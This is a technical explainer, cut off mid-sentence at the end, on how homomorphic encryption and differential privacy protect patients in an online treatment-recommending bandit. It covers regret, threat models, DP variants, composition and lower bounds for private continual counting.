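# Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Online Learning: What Each Protects and What Each Costs

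## How an online learner works and who can observe it

An online learner is an algorithm that makes decisions one after another and learns from the result of each. Web shops use online learners to choose which product to suggest, and news sites use them to choose which article to show. A phone app could also use one to recommend treatment A or treatment B to patients as they sign up, improving its recommendations by recording who recovers. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) uses a similar app as its motivating example.

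The app runs on health data, and two techniques limit what others can learn from it. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted, so a machine can run the learner without decrypting the data. Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise so that anything the learner releases would have been almost as likely if any one patient's data had been different. The two techniques protect against different people, depending on what the learner does with each patient and what it keeps afterwards.

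### One patient, one round

Each patient is a round with four steps. First, the app receives the patient's context, meaning the personal features available to the learner before it chooses, such as age and medical history. Second, the learner chooses an action, here A or B. Third, the patient later reports the outcome, and the app turns the report into a reward of 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise. Fourth, the learner updates itself from the result, and the next patient arrives. The operator, in this case the company behind the app, runs the computer on which all this happens.

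The learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. If a patient takes medicine A and recovers, nobody finds out what medicine B would have done. *Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits* (Azize and Basu, 2023) represents each patient as a list of potential reactions, one per medicine, and the learner sees only one entry. Researchers call a learning problem with this restriction a bandit, after the slot machine, and often call the actions arms.

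Because of this restriction, the learner can't always choose the drug that has worked best so far. Suppose the first patient on drug A recovers and the first patient on drug B does not. A learner that always picks the drug with the better record would never prescribe B again, even if B is the better drug.

Regret measures how well a learner copes with this. It is the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best action. In the simplest version the app ignores context, and each treatment has one fixed success rate. Write μ⋆ for the best treatment's success rate, Δₐ for how far treatment a falls short of it, and Nₐ for the number of patients who get a. The regret over T patients, as Azize, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy*, define it, is

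Regret(T) = T·μ⋆ − E[Σₜ rₜ] = Σₐ Δₐ·E[Nₐ]

where rₜ is the reward in round t and E takes the average over chance. If A helps 70% of patients and B helps 50%, and the learner gives B to 100 patients out of 1,000, the regret is 0.2 × 100, or 20 recoveries that did not happen.

How fast regret grows matters more than its size at any one time. In this example, a learner that always chooses by coin toss loses an average of 0.1 recoveries per patient, so its regret grows linearly. A good learner's regret grows more and more slowly. When the success rates are fixed and clearly different, regret can grow as slowly as log T, and a classical result that Azize and colleagues build on shows that no learner that does well on every such problem can improve on that order. When the rates may be arbitrarily close together, or depend on context, the standard guarantee is of order √T. Ignoring constants, √T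 is 100 at 10,000 patients and 1,000 at a million, so the loss per patient falls from 0.01 to 0.001 recoveries. By comparison, T^(3/4) is 1,000 at 10,000 patients and about 31,600 at a million.

### What the learner stores

A simple bandit stores two numbers per action, the count of patients who have received it and the sum of their rewards. After 100 patients, the app might have stored 90 patients and 63 recoveries for A, and 10 patients and 5 recoveries for B. The average rewards are 0.70 and 0.50.

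Many learners choose from these numbers by an upper confidence bound. For each action, the learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to the average reward so far, then picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as more patients try the action. An action can therefore win because it has done well or because few patients have tried it, in which case choosing it helps the learner find out how good it is. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári give an exact bonus in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. It falls roughly as one over the square root of the count, with a logarithmic correction. Without the correction, A scores 0.70 + 1/√90 = 0.805 and B scores 0.50 + 1/√10 = 0.816, so the next patient gets B.

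Once the app takes contexts into account, counts are no longer enough. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) gives the example of a web shop, where one record for everybody ignores that people want different things, while a separate record for each person prevents the shop from using what it learns about one person to serve another. The usual solution is a linear model. The learner turns each pair of context and action into a list of d numbers, the feature vector x, and assumes that the expected reward is θ·x, where θ is a list of d weights that is the same for all patients and unknown at the start.

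Suppose diabetes is the only context. Then x can have four entries: (1, s, 0, 0) for treatment A and (0, 0, 1, s) for treatment B, where s is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for anyone else. Weights of θ = (0.7, −0.4, 0.5, 0.2) would mean that A helps 70% of patients without diabetes and 30% of patients with it, while B helps 50% and 70%. The best treatment now depends on the patient, so regret compares each choice with the best one for that particular patient:

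Regret(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ θ·x(cₜ, a) − θ·x(cₜ, aₜ) ]

where cₜ is the context and aₜ the chosen action in round t.

To estimate θ the learner stores a matrix and a vector, both of them running sums over past rounds:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ  and  u = Σ x r

In each term, x is the feature vector of the action the patient received, and r is the reward. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes V invertible before there is much data. The estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹u, which is least squares with the estimate shrunk slightly towards zero. The simple bandit is the special case where x only indicates which action the patient received, so V has the counts on its diagonal and u has the reward sums.

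In the diabetes example, apart from λ, V contains the number of patients on A, the number of those with diabetes, and the same two counts for B. The vector u contains the number of recoveries in each of these groups. The stored statistics therefore amount to a small table of medical facts about the app's users, without names.

The confidence bound carries over. The learner scores each action by

θ̂·x + β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

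where β grows with the level of confidence the designer demands. The square root is large when few earlier patients resembled the current one. Say 200 patients have taken B, none of them with diabetes, and λ = 1. For a new patient without diabetes the root for treatment B is 0.07. For a new patient with diabetes it is 1.00, and the learner will quite likely try B. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call the principle optimism: the learner maintains a region around θ̂ that contains the true θ with high probability, and it chooses the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in that region. The learner in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) uses the same kind of score and keeps one matrix and one vector for each action. In the treatment app that comes to the same thing, since the zeros in x already split V into a block for A and a block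 for B.

Adding a patient to V and u takes little computation, but inverting V takes more, and the learner need not do it every time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues let the learner keep an old estimate until the determinant of V, a rough gauge of how much it has learned, has grown by a set factor. The number of refreshes then grows only as log T, and the regret guarantee stays almost the same. In one of their experiments, this needed about 350 times less computation. Refreshing rarely also helps private learners, because they must protect every new output based on patients' data.

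Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, study a learner that uses no bonus. It gives each action a probability and scales that probability down when the action's predicted result is poor. They proved that these gradual steps keep the learner trying actions long enough to learn from them, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. This learner keeps a fitted predictor instead of θ̂, but it goes through the same round as the others, and its predictor also comes from patients' data.

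### Why the sequence matters for privacy

Unlike a survey, which can publish its result once, the learner reuses its sums in every later choice, so patient 101's data can affect what every later patient sees.

In the example above, with 63 recoveries out of 90 on A and 5 out of 10 on B, patient 101 gets B. If patient 101 recovers, B's score becomes 6/11 + 1/√11 = 0.847, which still beats A's 0.805, and patient 102 gets B. If patient 101 does not recover, B's score drops to 0.756 and patient 102 gets A. Anyone who knows the earlier counts can therefore infer patient 101's outcome from patient 102's recommendation.

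Outsiders will rarely know the counts, but Zhou and Chowdhury, in a talk also titled *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits*, give an example in which an observer needs much less information. Bob has diabetes, and a health app usually prescribes him the same thing. Alice joins, tries a new diabetes treatment and is very happy with it. Bob's next recommendation changes. If Bob knows that Alice was the most recent user, he has reason to suspect that she has diabetes, even though he has seen only his own screen.

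A privacy guarantee has to cover the whole run because exposure continues beyond a single recommendation. Azize and Basu treat the T actions as answers to T questions, where someone probing the learner can choose each question based on the answers so far. Earlier patients also influence which treatments later patients try, and therefore which data the learner collects.

### Who can observe the learner

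The operator can learn the most about patient 101, because without protection it sees every context, every reward and all the stored statistics. Researchers often assume an honest-but-curious operator, which follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. Zhou and Chowdhury point out that the operator might also skip the noise it promised to add, or use the data for another purpose. DP therefore comes in versions that require different amounts of trust in the operator. Patients who trust the operator can let it add the noise (central DP), while those who don't can add noise on their own phones before sending anything (local DP). Shuffle DP falls in between. Patients send lightly randomised data through a shuffler, which mixes up a batch of messages so that the operator cannot tell who sent which.

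An intruder who copies the server's memory sees less than the operator, because the copy holds only the statistics stored at that moment, not the stream of patients. A court order can have the same effect as a break-in. In *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues describe how professional baseball collected urine samples for a statistical study of drug use. Criminal investigators later used the samples, breaching the privacy of 104 players who had tested positive. The paper calls an algorithm pan-private if its privacy guarantee holds even when its internal state becomes visible.

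One copy of the app's memory can expose someone if a group is small. If only one patient with diabetes has taken A, one entry of u is that patient's outcome. Two copies can reveal much more. An intruder who has the memory from just before and just after one patient can subtract, and the difference in V is that patient's x xᵀ. For a patient with diabetes on B, all four entries in B's block of V go up by 1, and the change in u shows whether the patient recovered. Dwork and colleagues found repeated intrusions hard to defend against in general. For one basic counting task, they proved an impossibility result for finite-memory algorithms that face as few as two unannounced intrusions. The memory at risk may also be on a shared device. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (2025) considers a library computer that one person uses after another, where the next user might inspect what the device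 has stored.

A later user, such as Bob, sees only their own recommendation and usually learns little from it. But later users can pool what they see, so Shariff and Sheffet ask for a guarantee that holds even if all of them collude against one earlier patient. The guarantee does not cover that patient's own recommendation, which the later users never see.

Someone who sees all of the learner's actions can learn about individual users from them. Azize and colleagues describe a doctor who runs a trial and publishes which medicine each patient received, while the patients' reactions are supposed to stay secret. If the learner ignores context, such as a patient's medical conditions, the published list depends on each patient only through the choices made afterwards. If it uses context, the patient's own entry also reveals something. For example, when the learner prescribes medicine B mostly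 to people with diabetes, a B next to somebody's name is a hint about their health. This hint gets stronger as the learner gets better at fitting treatments to patients.

Encryption adds one more party, the holder of the secret key, which is needed to decrypt ciphertexts (encrypted values). In *Encrypted Linear Contextual Bandit* (Garcelon, Perchet and Pirotta, 2021), the users hold this key. A patient's phone, for example, would encrypt the context and send it to the server. The server computes on ciphertexts and returns an encrypted choice. The phone decrypts the choice and later sends back an encrypted reward. The server has only the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt.

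Privacy then depends on keeping the secret key from the operator. If all patients share one key, any patient who passes it on exposes everyone's records. Dwork and colleagues had considered a similar defence against intruders, in which the curator keeps the decryption key in a small secret store. They thought it could support a rich class of algorithms, but they did not rely on it because a curator pressured into giving up its data could be pressured into giving up the secret store too.

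## What the two definitions promise

Cryptographers define a homomorphic encryption scheme by its operations and by a game that no realistic attacker should be able to win. The encrypted learner of Garcelon and colleagues uses five operations:

- KeyGen(N, D, κ) produces a public key pk and a secret key sk. D is the multiplicative depth, κ is the security level in bits, and N sets the size of a ciphertext.
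- Enc(pk, m) turns a message m into a ciphertext.
- Dec(sk, ct) turns a ciphertext back into its message.
- Add(ct₁, ct₂) produces a ciphertext that decrypts to m₁ + m₂.
- Mult(ct₁, ct₂) produces a ciphertext that decrypts to m₁ × m₂.

Many schemes also have a third key, which *Post-Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) calls the evaluation key. The operator needs it to add and multiply, but it does not decrypt anything.

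Suppose the operator of the treatment app stores an encryption of 5, the number of recoveries on B. When the next patient on B recovers, their phone sends Enc(pk, 1). The operator applies Add and now stores an encryption of 6, without having seen the 5, the 1 or the 6. A learner that uses contexts also needs Mult, because V and u are sums of products.

Each ciphertext contains a little random noise. Multiplication makes the noise grow quickly, and after more than D multiplications in a chain even the right key can't recover the message. A designer can choose a larger D at the start, but N must then grow at least in proportion to κ·D, and every operation gets slower. Garcelon and colleagues chose the CKKS scheme because it works on real numbers, though its results are approximate. In *Sphinx*, Tian, Zeng and colleagues built an online learner on the same scheme, and they write the CKKS rules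 for adding and multiplying with ≈ where the list above has exact results.

### The guessing game

The usual security standard is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). A referee generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker chooses two messages, say 0 for "did not recover" and 1 for "recovered". The referee flips a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted.

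Blind guessing wins half the time, so *CryptoRec* (2018) measures the attacker's advantage as

Advantage = 2·Pr[win] − 1

which is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The scheme is secure if the advantage is negligible for every attacker that runs in polynomial time, where "negligible" means that it shrinks faster than any polynomial in the security level grows.

The attacker has the public key and can encrypt 0 and 1. If encrypting the same message always gave the same ciphertext, the attacker could compare ciphertexts and win every time. Encryption therefore has to be randomized, so two patients who both recover send ciphertexts that look unrelated. This matters a lot for an app whose rewards are only 0 or 1.

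In a running app, though, phones decrypt results continually, and an attacker may see some of them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) gives a stronger game, IND-CPA^D, that accounts for this. The attacker can submit as many pairs of messages as it likes, have the scheme compute on the resulting ciphertexts, and ask for decryptions. The referee decrypts a result only if it would be the same whichever message of each pair was encrypted, because any other result could reveal the coin flip. A recommendation that changes when one patient recovers fails this test, so even the stronger game guarantees no protection once somebody sees that recommendation.

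### What encryption takes for granted

Both games assume an attacker with limited computing power. At κ = 128, breaking the scheme should take roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, which is out of reach in practice but would not stop an attacker with unlimited time. For CKKS, this estimate assumes that the ring learning with errors problem is hard, which nobody has proved.

Encryption also depends on keeping the secret key from the operator. Garcelon and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party generate the keys and send them only to the users. Patients can have their own keys through a procedure that converts ciphertexts from one key to another, but a trusted third party has to set that up too.

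Even with all of this in place, the patient can't tell whether the operator ran the right computation. Garcelon and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious operator. A dishonest operator could use the public key to encrypt "A" and send it to every patient, perhaps because the maker of A pays for it, and each phone would decrypt a valid A. Detecting this would require a separate proof that the operator followed the protocol. Garcelon and colleagues note that the operator would likewise need a way to verify the phones' answers if it saved time by letting them do some of the heavy computation.

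The guessing game also concerns only people without the key, and the patient has the key. A patient who decrypts a recommendation might be able to infer more than the chosen action. In the learner of Garcelon and colleagues, a determined patient could learn how the treatments rank for that patient, but not the underlying estimates. *CryptoRec* lists a separate property, circuit privacy, for schemes that must hide the computation from whoever decrypts the result.

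### A recommendation that gives away an outcome

Suppose treatments A and B each have 5 recoveries in 9 patients, and a tenth patient has taken B but not yet reported back. For simplicity, the learner picks the treatment with the higher success rate, with no bonus for uncertainty.

If the tenth patient recovers, B's rate becomes 6/10 = 0.60, which is higher than A's 0.56, and the next patient gets B. If not, B's rate becomes 5/10 = 0.50 and the next patient gets A. As with patients 101 and 102, an observer who knows the earlier outcomes and sees the next recommendation learns for certain whether the tenth patient recovered.

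Encrypting every stored value does not prevent this leak. The operator adds the tenth outcome to an encrypted total and compares the two rates under encryption, and the next patient's phone decrypts the recommendation. If it is B, the tenth patient recovered. Nobody without the key has read a ciphertext, but the recommendation reveals the outcome, and the app has to show the recommendation to be useful. The observer in this example already knows a great deal, but researchers have attacked recommenders using only their outputs.

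The only way to close this leak is to make the recommendation itself depend less on the tenth outcome, and differential privacy measures how much less. In the form that Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of data sets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for every set S of possible outputs. When δ = 0, researchers speak of pure DP.

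In the example, D and D′ differ in whether B's tenth patient recovered, and the output is the next recommendation. The learner above violates the inequality at every ε when δ = 0, since the probability of B is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Suppose it instead recommends the leading treatment with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. It then recommends B with probability 0.73 if the tenth patient recovered and 0.27 if not. The ratio is about e (2.72), so this one recommendation satisfies DP with ε = 1.

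Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a limit on what the observer can conclude. As *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* sets out, the odds after seeing an output are the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier the output is under one possibility than under the other. DP limits that multiplier to e^ε. An observer who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1 they can reach at most e to 1, which is a probability of

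e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73

So the observer who would otherwise have known the outcome for certain can be at most 73% sure of it. The same limit applies to an observer who sees all the learner's choices, if those choices together satisfy ε = 1.

Differential privacy's protection weakens quickly as ε grows. Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to at most 23% at ε = 1, but to 94% at ε = 5. These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everyone else's data, whereas encryption protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

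The other parameter, δ, allows for rare failures and must be very small. Consider an algorithm that publishes the record of one of n people, chosen at random. It satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone's record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith use this example and conclude that (ε, δ)-DP is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n. For 10,000 patients and ε = 0.1, that limit is one in a million.

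### What differential privacy never promises

Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. An insurer learns of the link from the results and raises premiums for smokers. Alice smokes, so she pays more, and she would have paid more even if she had never joined the study. No useful study could prevent this, because the insurer learned a fact about smokers in general. DP guarantees only that the insurer draws almost the same conclusions about Alice whether or not the study used her data.

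The same is true of the treatment app. If it shows that B works much better than A for people with diabetes, anyone who knows that Alice has diabetes can guess which treatment would suit her, whatever the value of ε. Hiding the difference between the treatments would defeat the purpose of the learner.

Facts about smaller groups get partial protection. If k people's data change together, the limit is roughly k times ε, as Shariff and Sheffet note. A family of four in an app with ε = 1 has a joint limit of 4, so an observer who is 50% sure of something they all share could become 98% sure.

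### What counts as one change

The inequality compares data sets that differ in one entry, so a bandit designer has to decide what counts as an entry. The simplest choice is to treat the data set as a reward stream, the list of the T rewards in order. Two streams are neighbours if they differ in one position, for example if B's tenth outcome changes from 0 to 1.

*Differential privacy for bandits and RL* points out that changing one reward changes the learner's later choices, and therefore the rewards it collects, so two real runs would hardly ever differ in only one position. It argues instead for treating the patients themselves as the data, each with a fixed response to every treatment. Two data sets are then neighbours if they differ in one patient.

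Azize and Basu call the version with reward lists View DP and the version with whole patients Table DP. The two are equivalent under pure DP, but Table DP is strictly stronger when δ is above zero. Azize and Basu can convert a View DP guarantee into a Table DP guarantee, but the conversion multiplies δ by K^T, where K is the number of actions. With two treatments and 100 patients, that factor is about 10³⁰, which leaves no guarantee. Azize and Basu leave open how much the conversion could be improved. The gap matters less in practice because, according to *Differential privacy for bandits and RL*, the noise mechanisms in existing private bandits satisfy Table DP too.

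Patients also don't always do what the app recommends. Azize and Basu therefore define Interactive DP, in which an adversary watches the recommendations and decides which treatment each patient takes. A learner that meets this definition protects even patients who ignore its advice. In later work on pure DP, Azize and colleagues adapted a similar model, in which the adversary reacts to the outputs, and showed that the resulting definition is equivalent to the one most of the bandit literature already used.

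Researchers must also decide whether a privacy definition covers contexts. *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (2018) defines "reward neighbours", which have identical contexts and differ only in one patient's rewards. A learner that is private under this definition hides whether a patient recovered but may reveal that the patient has diabetes. Azize and Basu also treat contexts as public, while Shariff and Sheffet protect the context and the reward together. Two papers can therefore report the same ε for very different amounts of protection.

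Differential privacy can be event-level, which protects a single entry in the stream, or user-level, which protects all the entries that belong to one person. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the example of a website where people assess their own symptoms during an epidemic. Event-level privacy hides any single visit, while hiding all of a person's visits requires user-level privacy and much more noise. Bandit research has mostly adopted the event-level version, as *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (2022) describes.

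If each patient uses the treatment app once, event-level and user-level guarantees are the same. If a patient comes back every month for a year, an event-level guarantee of ε = 1 covers each visit, but the limit for all twelve together is ε = 12, which corresponds to a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. An observer could become practically certain of anything the visits have in common, such as a chronic illness. *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* (2021) describes an intermediate version that protects all of a person's appearances within a window of w time steps.

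### Privacy loss adds up over rounds

In the example, the tenth patient's outcome stays in B's total and can influence every later recommendation. Suppose the learner flips a new weighted coin for each patient, and each flip on its own satisfies ε = 1. Ted proves that two independent releases at ε together satisfy 2ε, and by the same argument three satisfy 3ε. After three recommendations, the limit on how confident an observer who started at 50% can become rises from 73% to e³/(1 + e³), or 95%.

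The rule must also hold when later outputs depend on earlier ones, as they do in any online learner. The proof compares the two runs one step at a time. Given the same recommendations so far, the next one is at most e^ε times as likely in one run as in the other, and multiplying these per-step limits gives the limit for the whole sequence. This property, called adaptive composition, is also why the guarantee holds even though a changed reward affects later rounds.

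Simple addition is too pessimistic over many rounds. Under a rule known as advanced composition, which Shariff and Sheffet also cite, the loss grows with the square root of the number of releases k as long as ε is small. In its standard form, the total is

ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is a small extra failure probability that the designer chooses. Take 1,000 recommendations at ε = 0.01 each. Simple addition gives a total of 10, which is almost no protection. With δ′ at one in a million, the advanced rule gives about 1.8.

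A learner that rarely updates its estimate does better still. It can make any number of choices from one noisy estimate without further privacy loss, because those choices don't use the patients' records again. Azize and Basu also use parallel composition. If the learner splits the patients into separate episodes and computes each episode's noisy sum only from that episode's patients, each patient's data go into one sum and the privacy losses do not add up.

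### Who adds the noise

All of this limits what people can infer from the learner's outputs. Under central DP, the operator still reads every raw record, so it can look up whether the tenth patient on B recovered, whatever the value of ε. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point about a hacker who breaks into the server, since central DP does not protect the data on the machine. Encryption is meant to stop the operator from reading the data, but it does not limit what an observer can infer from the outputs, as DP does.

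For local DP, Ted's post describes a classic method, randomised response, which also works for the app. The patient flips a coin. On heads, the phone reports the true outcome. On tails, it flips again and reports "recovered" on heads and "not recovered" on tails. A patient who recovered reports a recovery with probability 75%, and one who did not with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The operator can't be sure whether any single report is true, but it can estimate the total. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients report a recovery. About 500 of the 1,000 reports are random, and about 250 of those say "recovered". That leaves about 150 recoveries among the 500 truthful reports, so the recovery rate is about 30%.

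OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that local DP also protects data intercepted on the way to the server, because the phone randomises the report before sending it. But its estimates are less accurate. In the example above, the coin flips alone give the estimated total an error of about 27 recoveries (one standard deviation). A trusted operator could provide the same ε with an error of about 1.3 recoveries by adding Laplace noise, the standard noise for pure DP, once to the exact total. NIST mentions that Apple used local DP to estimate which emojis are popular and got useful results only for the most popular ones.

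Shuffle DP needs less noise than local DP and more than central DP. Patients have to trust that the shuffler will not collude with the operator. If it colludes, only the small amount of noise added by their own phones protects them.

Joint DP changes which outputs the guarantee covers, because ordinary DP limits how personal recommendations can be. Suppose, as before, that A helps 70% of patients without diabetes and 30% of those with it, while B helps 50% and 70%. Ordinary DP with private contexts requires that switching a patient's diabetes status barely change that patient's own recommendation. At ε = 1, a learner that treats the two groups symmetrically must give at least 27% of patients the wrong treatment, however much it has learned. It therefore loses about 0.05 recoveries per patient without diabetes and 0.11 per patient with it, so regret grows linearly with the number of patients.

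Shariff and Sheffet avoid this by leaving out the patient's own recommendation. Two sequences S and S′ are t-neighbours if they are identical except for the context and reward in round t. The learner A is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every t, every such pair and every set E of possible later actions,

Pr[A(S)₍>t₎ ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′)₍>t₎ ∈ E] + δ

where A(S)₍>t₎ stands for the actions from round t + 1 onwards. The patient in round t can get exactly the right treatment, and everybody after them learns little about why.

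Joint DP comes from game theory. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) introduced it for a mediator who privately recommends a move to each player. The guarantee holds only until a player publishes their recommendation, so a patient in the app who posts their prescription online gives up part of the protection.

One way to get joint DP is to publish a noisy signal and let each person combine it with their own data. *Coordination Complexity* (2015) uses a lemma showing that this works whenever the public signal satisfies ordinary DP. In the app, the operator could publish noisy versions of V and u, and each phone could work out its own patient's recommendation. But the operator still collects the raw records to make the noisy signal, so this form of joint DP requires as much trust in the operator as central DP does.

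### Combining the two

NIST's post suggests computing a differentially private function under encryption to get the accuracy of central DP without a trusted operator. It also notes that secure computation is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. Tian and colleagues describe a scheme in which users encrypt their data, the operator adds up the ciphertexts, and noise is added to the sum while it is still encrypted.

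The noise must be added before decryption, or whoever decrypts sees the exact total. If the operator generates the noise, it knows the amount and can subtract it from any total it later sees decrypted. Against the operator, the combined guarantee also depends on the encryption's assumptions that the underlying problem is hard and the key is safe.

In the table, "up to ε" means the observer can learn a little, within the DP limit for the data the chosen definition covers. The columns for central and joint DP assume that the operator collects raw data. The last column assumes that the operator has no secret key and that noise unknown to the operator is added before decryption.

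| Observer | HE | Central DP | Local DP | Joint DP | HE plus DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious operator | Protected: it holds only ciphertexts | Not protected: it reads every raw record | Up to ε: reports are noisy when they arrive | Not protected: it reads every raw record | Protected: it holds ciphertexts and, at most, noisy results |
| Intruder who copies the server's memory | Protected if the secret key is elsewhere | Not protected if the server keeps raw records or exact sums | Up to ε: the memory contains only noisy reports | Not protected if the server keeps raw records or exact sums | Protected if the secret key is elsewhere |
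| Later users who pool their recommendations | Not protected: exact choices can reveal earlier outcomes | Up to ε: the noise covers the whole sequence of choices | Up to ε: the choices come from noisy reports | Up to ε, even if all of them collude | Up to ε: the noise goes in before phones decrypt |
| Someone who sees every action, including the patient's own | Not protected: the next choice revealed the tenth outcome | Up to ε for rewards; for contexts only if the definition covers them | Up to ε for reports; an action based on the true context can reveal it | Partly: the patient's own action can reveal their context | Depends on the DP version: with joint DP, the patient's own action can reveal their context |
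| Holder of the secret key who obtains the ciphertexts | Not protected: the key opens every record | No such key | No such key | No such key | Not protected if the ciphertexts hold raw records; up to ε if they hold only noisy results |

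## Proofs on the cost of differential privacy: running totals and simple bandits

Proofs about central DP, where a trusted operator adds the noise, show how much noise the treatment app needs, how many recoveries are lost because of it, and whether any other method could lose fewer.

The basic case is a single running total. After each patient, the app publishes the number of recoveries so far, and the whole list of published totals must satisfy ε-DP when one patient's outcome changes. A simple bandit stores one such total per action. The number of patients given each action needs no noise, because anyone who sees the actions can count them.

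### A running total in every round

For pure DP, the scale of the Laplace noise must equal the largest total amount by which one patient can change the published numbers, divided by ε. The noise's standard deviation is √2 times its scale.

If the operator adds separate noise to every published total, the first patient's outcome is part of all T totals, so the noise scale is T/ε. With ε = 1 and about a million patients (2²⁰), the standard deviation is about 1.5 million, more than the total. If the operator instead adds noise once to each outcome and publishes sums of the noisy outcomes, each patient affects only one noisy number and the scale is 1/ε. A total over t patients then contains t separate noises, so its standard deviation is √(2t)/ε, or about 1,450 after 2²⁰ patients with ε = 1.

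The binary tree mechanism falls between these extremes. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, credit it to two groups working independently: Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum in 2010, and Chan, Shi and Song. For 8 patients, the operator keeps a noisy sum for each of these 15 blocks, called nodes:

- 1–8
- 1–4, 5–8
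- 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

Patient 6's outcome enters four nodes: 6, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8. Every other patient's outcome also enters four nodes, so each node needs noise of scale 4/ε. To publish the total after patient 7, the operator adds three nodes: 1–4, 5–6 and 7. It draws each node's noise once and reuses it in every total that needs the node, so publishing more totals does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

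At this size, the tree is less accurate than adding noise to each outcome. With ε = 1, the noise in the total after patient 7 has a standard deviation of √3 × √2 × 4, or about 9.8, with the tree, and √14, or about 3.7, with noise on each outcome.

The tree wins on long runs because both of its costs grow slowly. With T = 2ʰ patients, each outcome enters h + 1 nodes and every total uses at most h of them, so the standard deviation is at most

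(h + 1)·√(2h) / ε

For 2²⁰ patients and ε = 1, the tree's noise has a standard deviation of 21 × √40, or about 133, compared with 1,450 for adding noise to every outcome. The two methods are equally noisy at about 2,000 patients. If 70% of a million patients recover, chance alone moves the number of recoveries by about 470, more than the tree's noise does. The operator can discard small nodes once a larger one covers them, and *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) gives the memory needed as order log T.

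### How little noise is possible

The 2010 work also proved a lower bound on the error. Compare a stream in which nobody recovers with streams in which exactly one block of k consecutive patients recovers. If every published total were within k/2 of the truth, an observer could tell which block it was. Each of these streams differs from the no-recovery stream in only k outcomes, so by group privacy, totals that identify any particular block must also occur on the no-recovery stream with probability at least about e^(−kε)/2. There are T/k blocks, and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so k, and therefore the error, must be at least of order log(T)/ε.

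With ε = 1, T = 2²⁰ and k = 10, the probabilities would add up to about 2.4, which is impossible. So for any method, there is a stream on which at least one of its million totals is off by 5 or more with probability above one half.

The lower bound of 5 is far below the tree's error of 133, and for sixteen years nobody knew which of the two could be improved. The tree's largest error over all rounds is of order log²(T)/ε, while the lower bound was of order log(T)/ε. In 2026 Bairaktari and colleagues raised the lower bound to order log²(T)/ε, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) established the same bound with a different proof. Under pure DP, no method can improve on the order of the tree's error, even if it sees the whole stream before publishing anything. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from releasing all the totals, not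 from releasing them live.

Harrison and Leeman start from a random stream and flip one block of outcomes at a random place. An attacker subtracts the flipped stream's true totals from the totals published for the original. The difference is just the method's error before the flipped block, and after it also includes a step of size k. To find the step, the attacker splits the stream into quarters, compares them, and repeats this until one block remains. Under DP, the attacker can do little better than guess, so the method's errors must hide the step at many levels of this search. There are about log T levels, and the errors they require add up.

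In *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Upadhyay (2026) attributes the original version of this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and sees the random hiding place as its main new idea. He also fills in several steps that the first preprint skipped. Harrison and Leeman report that they started from an earlier solution by Bairaktari and Larsen and used several AI models throughout.

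The result is asymptotic and does not apply to a run of a million patients. Harrison and Leeman's proof requires at least e⁵⁵⁰⁰ rounds, and its constant is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. For runs of realistic length, the older argument's error of 5 is still the more useful number.

Allowing a small δ doesn't reduce the error much either. Harrison and Leeman proved that the tree with Laplace noise still has error of the optimal order when δ is at most 1/T, and δ must be smaller than that to be safe. The error can be lower when events are rare. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a method whose error is of order log T + log² m when only m events happen in the whole run, which would suit an app that counts rare side effects.

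The constants leave room for improvement, and here the gains are large. Every method so far is a case of matrix factorisation. Write the outcomes as a list x and let A be the matrix that turns x into its running totals. The operator picks two matrices L and R with LR = A, and publishes
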